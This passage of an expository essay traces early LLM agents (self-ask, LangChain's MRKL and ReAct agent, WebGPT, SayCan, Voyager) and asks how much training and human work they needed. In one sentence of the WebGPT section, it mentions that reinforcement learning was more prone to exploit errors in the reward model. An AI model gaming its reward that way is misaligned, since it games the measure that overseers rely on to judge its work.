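Later in 2022, people found ways to get similar behaviour from prompts alone. One was self-ask, a method from Ofir Press and colleagues that addresses what they called the compositionality gap. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) explains that this gap measures how often a model can answer each part of a question but not the whole. Larger versions of GPT-3 improved faster at the parts than at combining them, so the gap did not shrink as models grew.

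Self-ask prompts the model to write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat until it can answer the original question. On three sets of questions designed for this kind of reasoning, it scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

The method also makes it easy to add a tool. Each new question starts with the words "Follow up:", so a program can recognise it, send it to a search engine and insert the result as the intermediate answer. In an example from Chase's *(WIP) agents (#171)*, the user asks for the hometown of the reigning men's US Open champion. The model's first follow-up question is who the champion is, and the search engine returns Carlos Alcaraz. The second is where Alcaraz is from, and the search engine returns El Palmar in Spain, which the model gives as its answer.

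The model has only one tool, so it doesn't have to choose between tools, but it still decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. It extracts the search terms without any of the training that Karpas and colleagues had needed to extract inputs for a calculator.

Another forerunner had no wrapper. *You are GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) linked to a prompt by Riley Goodside that let GPT-3 do arithmetic, edit text and look things up on Wikipedia by writing Python commands. A person pasted each command into Python, then pasted the output back into the prompt. As in ReAct, a stopping rule kept GPT-3 from inventing the results. The person's part was mechanical, so a short program could do it instead. Chase's library, LangChain, appeared a week later.

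### An agent from tool descriptions

LangChain's first general-purpose agent was called "zero-shot-react-description". "Zero-shot" means that its prompt contains no worked examples, "react" refers to the ReAct loop, and "description" means that the model chooses a tool based on a short description of each one. A programmer supplies each tool as a name, a description and a function that takes text and returns text.

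LangChain later published the full prompt in its documentation, and the example runs from November 2022 already follow the same format. The prompt has these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer the questions "as best you can" with the tools below |
| Tool list | For example, "Search: useful for when you need to answer questions about current events" |
| Format | A Thought, an Action that "should be one of" the tool names, an Action Input and an Observation |
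| Repetition | A note that this sequence "can repeat N times" |
| Ending | "I now know the final answer", followed by the answer |
| Start | "Begin!", the user's question and the word "Thought:" |

In one of Chase's examples, the question was "What is the age of Olivia Wilde's boyfriend raised to the 0.23 power?" Answering it required both a search engine and a calculator. The model searched for the boyfriend and found Harry Styles, searched for Styles's age and found 28, and sent "28^0.23" to the calculator. The calculator was a second prompt that had the language model turn the expression into a line of Python, which the program then ran. The answer was about 2.15.

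The code around the model was simple. A parser read the last two lines of the model's output, which had to begin with "Action:" and "Action Input:". If they didn't, the program stopped with an error. Otherwise it ran the tool and continued the loop, which had no step limit. According to LangChain's *Commit Graph* (2023), Chase improved the parsing on 25 December and added logic for stopping agents four days later.

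LangChain moved both of the router's jobs into the prompt. The tool descriptions guided the model's choice of tool and could also explain what input to send. For instance, the description of a database tool included an instruction to phrase the input as a question. A developer could add a tool by writing another line of English, without the retraining that MRKL's router needed for each new expert.

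Chase's examples show that this could work, but not how often. In the experiments with ten examples in the prompt, a plain prompt handled regular wording perfectly but failed on less regular wording, which is a reason for caution. A prompt that only describes a format also depends on the model to follow instructions, which base models do poorly. These wrappers therefore depend on how the underlying models were trained, even if the person writing the wrapper did none of that training.

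### What LangChain took from MRKL

The file containing this agent opens with the words "Attempt to implement MRKL systems" and a link to the paper by Karpas and colleagues. The agent's description in the same file is "Agent for the MRKL chain". But the agent's official name refers to ReAct, and Chase wrote in the documentation that the agent used the ReAct framework to choose its tools.

Both names are partly right. Like MRKL, the agent has a collection of interchangeable tools and a component that chooses among them. Its written thoughts and repeated cycle of action and observation come from ReAct. *Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly credits MRKL with modular routing and ReAct with popularizing the loop. LangChain left out the trained router, to which Karpas and colleagues had devoted most of their paper.

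As a result, "MRKL" came to mean two different things. A reader who knew the name only from LangChain could easily conclude that AI21 had built its router by prompting. LangChain has since deprecated its MRKL agent and moved it to a package for old code, but the *mrkl* reference page still describes the code as an attempt to implement MRKL.

### From side project to company

*Commit Graph* (Chase, 2022) records the first version of LangChain on 24 October 2022 and a version of ReAct two days later, less than a month after the ReAct paper came out. Chase has since described LangChain as a side project of perhaps 800 lines. In an introduction published that week, LangChain (2022) said that a few projects seen on Twitter had inspired the library and that much of the early code was an attempt to recreate them. The first project listed was self-ask with a search engine.

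At first, the library offered mainly chains rather than loops. LangChain's timeline dates the first general-purpose agents to December 2022. Chase added the code on 22 November but labelled it work in progress, which may explain the difference. According to the timeline, these agents wrote their tool calls in JSON, a structured data format, whereas the November code read plain lines of text.

LangChain let programmers create an agent in a few lines of code, but it hid the prompt that told the model what to do. In January 2023 a contributor named Jason Liu wanted to change the opening words of that prompt and found them several layers down in the code. Liu's fix let programmers pass in their own wording. Liu later found that the documentation described another way to do this, but it involved more than the job required. By that summer, according to Chase, LangChain was getting a lot of negative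 feedback. People complained about hidden prompts, updates that broke their programs and outdated documentation, but most of all they wanted more control.

Hidden prompts also make such libraries weak evidence that agents take very little work. The few lines that a user writes call a prompt, a parser and a loop that somebody else wrote.

Chase and colleagues responded with LangGraph, a separate library that they released in early 2024 with a promise of no hidden prompts. By then the old prompt format was also less necessary, because OpenAI had added function calling to its API in 2023. This let a model return a tool call in a form that programs could read directly, and LangChain adopted it as its preferred method. Other developers went back to training. *The Prompt Report* (2024) lists several systems similar to MRKL, including Toolformer and Gorilla, and notes that most involved some fine-tuning.

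LangChain released version 1.0 in October 2025, three years after its first code. The same day, the company announced $125 million in new funding at a $1.25 billion valuation and reported 80 million downloads a month. Chase wrote that the new version focused on the "core tool-calling loop", which had become synonymous with "agents". The models, the format of tool calls and programmers' control over prompts had all changed, but the basic cycle of calling a model, running a tool and returning the result remained.

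### Whether a router is an agent

LangChain's agents began as routers, and mostly only the name changed. *Routing Chains* (Chase, 2022), in its version of 21 November 2022, explains that some applications need a router to decide which tools to call, depending on what the user asks. The next day's version has nearly the same text, with "agent" in place of "router". The code changed just as little. The "router loop" in *Custom Routing Chains*, a design document for the earlier version, has the same steps in the same order as the "agent loop" that replaced it.

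Changing the name cannot have made the program more of an agent. Which name was more accurate depends on what the program did, and routers differ a lot in what they do.

A router that acts once is an agent only in the weakest sense. The example in LangChain's *Route between multiple Runnables* classifies a question as about LangChain, Anthropic or something else, then passes it to the matching prompt. This is a policy, because it selects an action, but the router gets no feedback on the result. If the Anthropic branch started returning gibberish, the router would keep sending questions there, so it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. Describing the router as wanting people to get good answers also doesn't help us predict its behavior any better than saying that it sorts questions by topic.

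Repeated routing with a language model is different because each choice can depend on the result of the last one. In another of Chase's examples, the question was who had released an album called *The Storm Before the Calm*, and whether any of that artist's albums were in a database. The search result broke off after the name "Alanis", but the model queried the database for Alanis Morissette, presumably because it had learned the surname in training. After finding that the artist was listed, it queried the database for her albums and got *Jagged Little Pill*. If she had not been listed, a capable model could have skipped the second query. This system has the same claim to agency as any other language model in a loop with tools, and "agent" was the more informative name for it.

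*The Prompt Report* also counts MRKL as an agent, calling it "one of the simplest formulations of an agent" because its router can make several calls before answering. Karpas and colleagues did allow one expert's output to go to another, but their experiments involved only one call to one calculator. The experiments therefore provide evidence about reading a request accurately but little about acting on results.

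A loop alone does not make a router an agent in the stronger senses either. The design document points out that a router does not have to be a language model, although nearly all of them were. Suppose a programmer writes one by hand with three rules:

- If there is no result yet and the question contains a number, send the question to the calculator.
- If there is no result yet and the question contains no number, send it to the search engine.
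- If there is a result, return it as the final answer.

This router would fit into LangChain's loop and handle "What is 12 + 7?" and "Who is the reigning men's US Open champion?" well enough. The question about Olivia Wilde's boyfriend contains a number, so the router would send the whole sentence to the calculator, which couldn't evaluate it. If the search engine returned "service unavailable", the router would give that as the answer. It would receive the same error message as a language model, but it has no rule for distinguishing an error from a result.

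The programmer could add a rule for errors and another for questions about ages. The router would then handle those cases because the programmer had thought of them, much as a thermostat handles cold rooms because its designer had thought of them. The router and a programmer who keeps improving its rules would together pass Kenton and colleagues' test.

A system with hand-written rules can, in principle, be an agent. People wrote the rules of traditional chess programs, yet it is useful to predict such a program's moves by assuming that it wants to win. Those rules include a search through possible continuations, so the program can find a good reply in a position that no programmer considered. The three-rule router has nothing comparable for questions in English. It would need a component that could interpret ordinary language to respond sensibly to a request or an error message that its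 author did not anticipate, and in 2022 the practical choice was a language model.

The terms in LangChain's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* reflect this division of labour. The "Agent" is the language model that decides what to do, and the "AgentExecutor" is the loop. In the code of November 2022, a single class called Agent had contained both. The later terms attribute the decisions to the language model, though it still needs the executor to carry them out.

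## What "no reinforcement learning on the language model" meant

The agents of 2022 impressed people partly because their builders had used no reinforcement learning on the language model. That phrase may mean just that nobody trained the model for the task at hand, or more strictly that nobody trained any part of the system after pretraining. Most of the 2022 systems fit only some of its meanings. Even people who studied OpenAI's models closely were wrong about whether the phrase applied to them.

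### Four meanings of the phrase

From the weakest statement to the strongest, the phrase can mean:

- No reinforcement learning on this task. Nobody rewarded the language model for doing the job it now does.
- No reinforcement learning on the language model at any time. This also rules out earlier training by the model's developer, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- No reinforcement learning anywhere in the system, including robot skills and affordance functions.
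- No further training of any kind. Every part is either ordinary code or a model that has had only pretraining.

Each statement implies the ones above it but not the ones below. Someone who writes a ReAct prompt for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 does no reinforcement learning for the task, but OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to make the model follow instructions better.

SayCan's language model, PaLM, was never trained with reinforcement learning, but the robot system around it was. Ahn and colleagues found that skills trained by behaviour cloning succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning, but the researchers still needed reinforcement learning to train the value functions.

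Karpas and colleagues describe no reinforcement learning in any part of MRKL's calculator system, but they trained ten extra prompt tokens on example questions. ReAct on PaLM satisfies all four statements, because it consists of a pretrained model, a prompt and ordinary code.

Researchers can therefore describe a system accurately and still leave a misleading impression. Huang and colleagues write that Inner Monologue needs no additional training "beyond a frozen language model and pre-trained robotic skills". That exception is large, since the kitchen robot's skills came from 68,000 demonstrations by people operating robots remotely and 12,000 successful attempts by the robots themselves.

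### How OpenAI trained its models

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT, a family of models tuned to follow instructions, had become the default in its API. OpenAI tuned the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it described in three steps. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by contractors. It then trained a reward model to predict which of two answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, it used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. This training took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, yet the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

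A footnote added that the versions in the API used a "similar but slightly different training method", but many readers missed it. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an essay that had blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback for odd behaviour in text-davinci-002. Its author had discussed the model with dozens of people over several months, and none had pointed out the mistake.

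OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers, which settled most of the question:

| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Pretraining on text and code | None to follow instructions; it is a base model |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters scored 7 out of 7 |
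| text-davinci-003 | An improved version of text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning with PPO against a reward model |

*OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a copy of OpenAI's table of models, likewise describes text-davinci-002 as "trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning". OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes a different model with a similar name, a base model that replaced older GPT-3 models.

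text-davinci-002 was not itself trained with reinforcement learning, but it may have learned from models that were. When asked which models had written the top-rated outputs, Jan Leike of OpenAI said they were a mix of previously trained models, with very few base models if any. His answer leaves open whether reinforcement learning had shaped some of those models. If so, text-davinci-002 learned to copy the results.

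It is unclear how much the difference between the two methods mattered. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one contributor credits most of ChatGPT's success to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another replies that switching from supervised tuning in text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning in text-davinci-003 had a real but modest effect in head-to-head comparisons.

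Instruction tuning of either kind may have mattered more to the agents. With ReAct, text-davinci-002 solved ten more of the household games than PaLM, even though Yao and colleagues gave it the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. They suggested that training to follow human instructions might explain the result, but the two models also differed in pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

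### The training behind each system

The last column of this table gives the strongest of the four statements that holds for each system.

| System and language model | Training of the language model after pretraining | Other trained parts | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household planning, GPT-3 (plain method) | Probably none | None | None, and no further training |
| Household planning, GPT-3 (full method) | Probably none | A second language model, trained to compare the meanings of sentences | None anywhere |
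| Household planning, Codex 12B | More prediction, on source code | The same second model in the full method | None anywhere |
| SayCan, PaLM 540B | None | Skills and value functions | None on the language model |
| SayCan, FLAN 137B | Supervised instruction tuning | Skills and value functions | None on the language model |
| Inner Monologue, simulated tabletop, InstructGPT 1.3B | Instruction tuning with human feedback, probably supervised | A pick-and-place policy cloned from 20,000 demonstrations | Probably none anywhere |
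| Inner Monologue, real tabletop, InstructGPT 1.3B | The same | A ready-made object detector | Probably none anywhere |
| Inner Monologue, kitchen, PaLM 540B | None | Skills, value functions and a detector of success | None on the language model |
| MRKL's calculator test, Jurassic-1 7B | None to its weights | Ten prompt tokens | None anywhere |
| ReAct, PaLM 540B | None | None | None, and no further training |
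| ReAct, text-davinci-002 | Supervised instruction tuning | None | None anywhere, at least directly |
| Early LangChain, a model of the programmer's choice | Depends on the model | None in the wrapper | Depends on the model |

In the household experiments, Huang and colleagues identify GPT-3 by its size, not its API name. They released the paper shortly before InstructGPT became the default and describe the models as pretrained, so they probably used base models.

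Codex counts as a base model because nobody had trained it to follow instructions or please raters, although *OpenAI Codex (language model)* describes it as a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on source code.

The tabletop versions of Inner Monologue are harder to classify. Inner Monologue cites OpenAI's research on reinforcement learning from human feedback as the source of its InstructGPT model. But Huang and colleagues used the model through the API, and the footnote in OpenAI's announcement covers the API versions. The smaller InstructGPT models in the API had the same supervised training as text-davinci-002, so the model they used probably did too.

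LangChain did not include a language model, so the programmer had to name one. Replacing "text-davinci-002" with "text-davinci-003" in the settings gave the agent a model trained by reinforcement learning, without changing the prompt, the tools or the loop.

### WebGPT

The absence of reinforcement learning is weak evidence of how much training a system needed. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, a program gave the model a written summary that included the question and the text of the current page. The model replied with a command, such as one to run a search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. After gathering quotations, it wrote an answer with references.

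Nakano and colleagues wrote that a pretrained model could not use this browser, because it would not know the format of the commands. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They used this data in four ways:

- In behaviour cloning, they trained GPT-3 to reproduce the demonstrators' commands.
- They trained a reward model to score answers. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A lead of one point corresponds to about 73%.
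- In reinforcement learning, PPO adjusted the cloned model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.
- In rejection sampling, the system produced 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one with the highest score. This uses more computation for each question but does not change the weights.

The best system combined behaviour cloning with selecting the best of 64 answers, without reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

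When each question got only one attempt, people preferred the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning to those of the cloned model 58% of the time. Rejection sampling raised this to 68%, and adding reinforcement learning to it gave little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest that rejection sampling's many attempts let the system visit more websites and judge what it had found with hindsight. They also suspect that reinforcement learning was more prone to exploit errors in the reward model.

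Yao and colleagues contrast ReAct with WebGPT, which they say relied on expensive human feedback for reinforcement learning. The feedback was expensive, but WebGPT's best version used no reinforcement learning anywhere in the system, whereas SayCan did use some. The more important difference is that WebGPT needed thousands of demonstrations and comparisons, while ReAct needed six worked examples to answer questions from Wikipedia. ReAct's task was also easier in some ways, with only three commands and short answers.

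### Three training objectives

Pretraining, behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning each adjust a network's weights, θ, to make some quantity as large as possible:

| Method | Quantity to maximise | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Σ log p_θ(w_j \| w_1, …, w_{j−1}) | Existing text |
| Behaviour cloning | Σ log π_θ(a_t \| c_t) | Recorded demonstrations |
| Reinforcement learning | E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π_θ | The system's own attempts |

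In the first row, w_j is the token at position j. In the second, a_t is the action the demonstrator took in context c_t. In the third, τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its total reward, and E is the average over trajectories that the current policy produces.

The first two formulas have the same form. Training with either one raises the probability of whatever came next in a fixed record, and neither contains a reward. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system learns from its own attempts, so changing the weights also changes the data.

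Suppose that people looking for a fact online type in the whole question 80% of the time and search for a key name the other 20%. In this invented example, typing in the whole question works 30% of the time and searching for the name works 90% of the time. A perfect clone would copy this mixture and succeed 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 42% of the time. Reinforcement learning could shift the system towards always searching for the name, which would raise its success rate to 90%.

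Filtering the data gives a result in between. Out of 100 searches, 24 succeed by searching for the whole question and 18 by searching for the name. A system that copies only these 42 successes will search for the name 43% of the time, which raises its success rate to about 56%. If it then copies only its own successes, the rate rises to about 72%, and further rounds bring it closer to 90%.

This is no coincidence. For a reward of 1 or 0, the usual formula for improving a policy by reinforcement learning is

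∇E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | c_t)],

where ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights. Failed attempts have R = 0 and drop out. What remains is behaviour cloning on the system's own successes, with fresh attempts after every update.

Fine-tuning text-davinci-002 on top-rated outputs resembles a round of this filtering, although other models wrote those outputs. Its training therefore differs less from text-davinci-003's than the labels "supervised" and "reinforcement" suggest. The two methods still differ, as a commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* pointed out. Fine-tuning copies a fixed set of outputs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating the outputs it learns from, which may make it more likely to push a model into unwanted habits.

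The same example shows why rejection sampling can work so well without changing the weights. If the 42% clone makes four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.58⁴, or about 89%, and a perfect judge would then pick a successful one. WebGPT's reward model was an imperfect judge, but it chose from up to 64 answers.

### Whether pretraining already teaches a model to act

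Pretraining and behaviour cloning have the same form, so one can argue that pretraining on human text is already behaviour cloning of people who act. For example, someone might write in a forum post, "I searched for the error message and found nothing, so I searched for the model number instead." The first half of the sentence records an action and its result, and the second half records the next action. A network that learns to predict the second half from the first is learning to change its search after a failure, which PaLM had to do in ReAct.

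Many kinds of text might teach such things, including recipes, repair guides, travel diaries and novels. PaLM's training data also included conversations and code from GitHub. On this argument, "no reinforcement learning" is true of PaLM but does not mean "no training on action". Prompting would then take little effort partly because pretraining had already taught the model much of what WebGPT needed demonstrations to learn.

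One objection is that most text doesn't record actions together with their results. An encyclopedia article describes a sponge but not what happens when someone picks one up. A recipe usually lists the actions but not what the cook saw after each one. Ahn and colleagues make the related point that language models don't observe how their outputs affect any physical process. Cloning a person's next action also works badly if the person based it on something they saw but didn't write down.

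Writing is the only kind of action that human text directly records, so pretraining is behaviour cloning of writers. It clones the behaviour of cooks, shoppers and programmers only to the extent that writers recorded what those people observed and did.

Pretraining also differs from ordinary behaviour cloning because it trains the network to predict all of the text, including the observations. Behaviour cloning of a browser user would train it to predict only the user's commands. ReAct's wrapper needed its stopping rule because the model had learned to predict observations too.

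The results of 2022 support a moderate version of the argument. On the shopping test, one example in the prompt worked about as well as training on a thousand demonstrations, so pretraining must have supplied something that otherwise takes many demonstrations to teach. Nakano and colleagues had named the model's ignorance of a command format as the obstacle, and ReAct shows that a few examples in a prompt can easily fix this.

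The argument applies only partly to robots. People often write that they picked up a sponge, but they almost never describe how they moved each joint of their arm. A prompted language model could therefore choose the step "pick up the sponge" for the kitchen robot, but the movement had to come from demonstrations on real robots.

The argument also doesn't address Butlin's 2022 objection, because a network that copies other people's actions hasn't learned from the effects of its own outputs, no matter how many of those actions its training text contains.

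## Human work inside the exemplars, skills and tools

Pretraining supplied much of the 2022 systems' knowledge, but people still had to write exemplars, demonstrate and judge robot skills, and decide which commands a system could use. ReAct used 28 worked examples across its four tests, while SayCan's robot skills drew on 68,000 demonstrations. When judging how easy these agents were to build, the totals matter less than how much of the work people have to repeat for the next task.

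### What an exemplar contains

Yao and colleagues picked tasks at random from the training data and wrote thoughts between the actions that solved them. They prepared six exemplars for HotpotQA, three for Fever, one for WebShop and three for each of the six types of ALFWorld game. More exemplars did not improve the results on HotpotQA and Fever, the two Wikipedia tests.

In one ALFWorld exemplar, the task is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. It takes eight commands, and the five thoughts between them do several jobs:

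- They split the goal into steps: find a lettuce, take it, clean it in the sink and put it on the table.
- They suggest where to look, starting with the fridge.
- They record progress ("Now I find a lettuce") and name the next step ("Next, I need to take it").

The fridge turns out to contain a cup, an egg and two potatoes, so the exemplar also shows what to do when the first guess is wrong.

PaLM imitated this style closely. Its first thought in the knife game was the first thought of the lettuce exemplar with "knife" and "countertop" swapped in. PaLM had to come up with the likely locations of a knife itself, and its list didn't narrow the search much because it included nine of the eleven kinds of location in the room, even the toaster and the garbage can.

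The Fever exemplars also showed PaLM how much evidence a verdict needed. Each possible verdict had one exemplar, and the one for "not enough information" used the claim that the song "Beautiful" reached number two in 2003. Wikipedia gave the chart position but not the year. PaLM applied this standard too readily when it checked the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program. After two searches, it repeated the exemplar's phrase "not sure if this claim is true or not" and answered "not enough information", although the claim is false.

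BUTLER, the imitation learner that ReAct beat on ALFWorld, had about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of game, compared with ReAct's three. The difference probably overstates how much human effort ReAct saved, because Yao and colleagues mention an "expert policy" for these games, which suggests that a program produced BUTLER's trajectories. The comparison on WebShop is fairer, because people recorded the 1,012 trajectories that a single exemplar replaced.

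A finished prompt also doesn't show the work that went into getting it right. Ahn and colleagues built SayCan's text-only simulator because they could not easily tune the prompt on the full robot system. They learned to number the steps and put each on its own line. They found that using the same object in too many examples distorted that object's scores in planning.

### Demonstrations and raters behind the robot

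SayCan's skills took far more human work to build than its prompt. Over 11 months, people steered a fleet of 10 robots through 68,000 demonstrations, using virtual-reality controllers for the arm and a joystick for the base. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, but only the 12,000 successful ones, about 4%, were useful for behaviour cloning.

Three raters also watched the video of each attempt and judged whether it had succeeded. They flagged attempts in which the robot hit something, disturbed unrelated objects or had been given an impossible command, and the researchers left these out of the training data. Ahn and colleagues give no total for this work, but three raters watching every autonomous attempt would come to 828,000 viewings.

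The researchers trained the value functions in a simulator, which somebody had to build and supply with its own demonstrations. They also ran 366 evaluations of their models on real robots, with a person resetting the scene as needed.

All this produced 551 skills in seven families, covering 17 objects. The main tests used only some of these skills, because knocking objects over is rarely part of a longer task and opening drawers was too unreliable. Not all the skills in the tests were learned. The robot used a conventional motion planner to put things down.

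Even the learned affordances needed adjustment by hand. The value function for picking things up gave a number v that did not behave like a probability, so Ahn and colleagues converted it with

affordance = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A raw value of 0.35 becomes 0.5, and anything above 0.5 becomes 1. They set the two limits by experiment.

The paper's list of contributions suggests that connecting the language model was a small part of the project. Of its 45 authors, 27 helped build the robot-learning infrastructure and 15 worked on the data. Only five designed or implemented SayCan itself, the method for combining a language model with the skills. Some people appear in more than one group.

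### Commands, parsers and step limits

Somebody also has to decide what the model may do and how a program will read its output. Yao and colleagues chose the three Wikipedia commands and limited attempts to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever, because they had found that more steps did not help. Fewer than 1.5% of the correct answers on either test used all the steps allowed.

ALFWorld and WebShop came with their own commands and text descriptions. When a player opens a fridge in ALFWorld, the game lists the contents by name, so PaLM didn't have to recognise objects by sight. A physical robot would need a vision system to identify the objects, or a person to type in their names, as in the kitchen tests of Inner Monologue.

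A parser may be only a few lines of code, but it can determine whether a system works at all. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) tested GPT-4o on ALFWorld, where it failed every game because it kept putting explanations before its commands, which the parser could not handle. The researchers chose not to write a more tolerant parser because the other models had not had one. That was fair to the other models, but GPT-4o's score of zero is therefore evidence about its output format and only weak evidence about its ability to plan.

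### Skills that a model writes

By 2023, a language model could do some of this work. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft better tools. GPT-4 proposed each task based on what the player was carrying, what was nearby and which earlier tasks had succeeded, then wrote a program to carry it out. A separate GPT-4 prompt judged whether the program had worked, a job that SayCan had left to human raters.

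If the program failed, GPT-4 received the error messages and the judge's criticism and tried again, for up to four rounds. If the program worked, Voyager stored it in a skill library with an embedding of its description. For each new task, Voyager retrieved the five most relevant programs, and GPT-4 could call them in its new code.

The model did some of these jobs better than people had. Wang and colleagues tried a hand-designed sequence of tasks, which required expert knowledge of Minecraft, but it worked less well than letting GPT-4 choose the tasks. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of different items discovered by 93%, and removing the judge reduced it by 73%. But only a strong model could take over the programming. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

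The library itself mainly saved Voyager time. Wang and colleagues started the system in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, but it needed fewer rounds of prompting with the library (averages of 18 to 21 per task, compared with 26 to 36). They also gave the library to their version of AutoGPT, a popular program that has a model split a goal into subgoals and pursue them in a loop. AutoGPT's successes rose from none to 4 out of 12, so the library helped but did not make up for lacking the rest of Voyager's scaffold.

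People still did a good deal of the work. Wang and colleagues supplied the functions for basic actions such as mining and crafting, and built helpful messages into them. When GPT-4 tried to make a stick without enough wood, for example, it got a message that it needed two more planks. They also wrote the prompts and set the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible. GPT-4 could not see the game, so when it built a house, people had to criticise its work or plan the steps. It also made mistakes, such as proposing to craft a copper sword, which does not exist in the game.

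*Odyssey* (2024) instead gave models a ready-made skill library for Minecraft. With this library, models with 8 billion weights performed about as well as Voyager with GPT-4. A better library can therefore partly compensate for a weaker model.

### Exemplars that match the task

Every ALFWorld prompt in the ReAct paper used exemplars from the same type of game as the one to be played. Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati tested how much this mattered in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They changed the exemplars in 12 ways without changing the games. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games in each condition, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60 because they cost more to run.

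| Change to the exemplars | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary ReAct) | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| The same, without naming objects or places | 41% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| Thoughts replaced with a platitude | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Order reversed within each thought | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30% | 50% |
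| Failed actions in place of helpful thoughts | 43.3% | 47% | 50% | 53.3% |
| Failed actions with explanations | 41.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50% |
| Different goal locations and some useless actions | 30% | 42.5% | 23.3% | 46.6% |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1% | 39.5% | 50% | 43.3% |
| One exemplar of each of the six types | 32% | Prompt too long | 23.3% | 50% |
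| One of the two from another type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
| Both from another type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

(The platitude was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step".)

The most important result, in the last row, is that every model failed almost every time when both exemplars came from another type of game. Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct succeeded because the exemplars resembled the test tasks, and that the models were retrieving and adapting an example instead of reasoning.

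Part of this collapse may have happened simply because the models didn't know the commands they needed. ReAct's original prompt doesn't list the game's commands, so the model has to learn them from the exemplars. Verma and colleagues gave the models cooling exemplars for cleaning games, and those exemplars probably never showed a command such as "clean lettuce 1 with sinkbasin 1".

Two further tests are harder to explain this way. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when its exemplars showed putting one object somewhere and the task was to do the same with two. Its success rate fell from 18% to zero when the exemplars showed heating objects, which includes picking them up and placing them, and the task was only to put an object somewhere. The model seems to have relied heavily on the overall pattern of its exemplars, even when they contained everything the task required.

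The other rows are less damaging to ReAct than Verma and colleagues suggest. They say the synonyms severely affected Claude 3 Opus, but its score fell by only about seven points, and with 60 games the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The synonyms ruined GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance but did not hurt GPT-3.5 Instruct's. Three of the four models also did about as well with one matching exemplar as with two.

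Replacing the thoughts with a platitude made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and may have helped GPT-4. But it cut the success rate of Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models at ordinary ReAct, from 56.6% to 30%.

Yao and colleagues had claimed that ReAct was robust to the choice of prompt because it beat acting without thoughts in all six trials, with relative gains of 33% to 90%. But the prompts in those trials were different pairs and orderings of the same three exemplars, all of the right type. The trials show that ReAct keeps its advantage when one suitable exemplar replaces another, but its performance could still collapse when none is suitable.

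The 2025 version of the critique adds a comparison with acting alone, and the results vary widely by model. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 won 70% of its games without thoughts and only 26.7% with them, while Claude 3 Opus won 43.3% without and 56.6% with. So the thoughts that people had carefully written into the exemplars helped some models and apparently got in the way of others. (This version also gives GPT-3.5 Instruct's score with ordinary ReAct as 50.7%, not 44.7%.)

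Bhambri and colleagues also ran the tests on WebShop, where no model exceeded 8% in any condition. PaLM had scored 40% with ReAct. They suggest that choosing shopping requests at random may have removed any resemblance to the exemplars. I find no support for this in the original setup, where one exemplar about buying deodorant was used for 500 varied requests.

 

With scores this low, the WebShop results reveal little about which parts of the prompt mattered.

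Bhambri and colleagues finished these experiments in September 2024, so they did not test the models of 2025 and 2026. Those models should depend less on exemplars for the format of a command, but these experiments cannot show whether they also handle exemplars of the wrong type better.

### Work paid once and work paid again

| System | Done once | Repeated for each new kind of task |
|---|---|---|
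| BUTLER in ALFWorld | The game and the training program | About 100,000 expert trajectories |
| ReAct in ALFWorld | The game, the loop and the parser | Three annotated games, though one may be enough |
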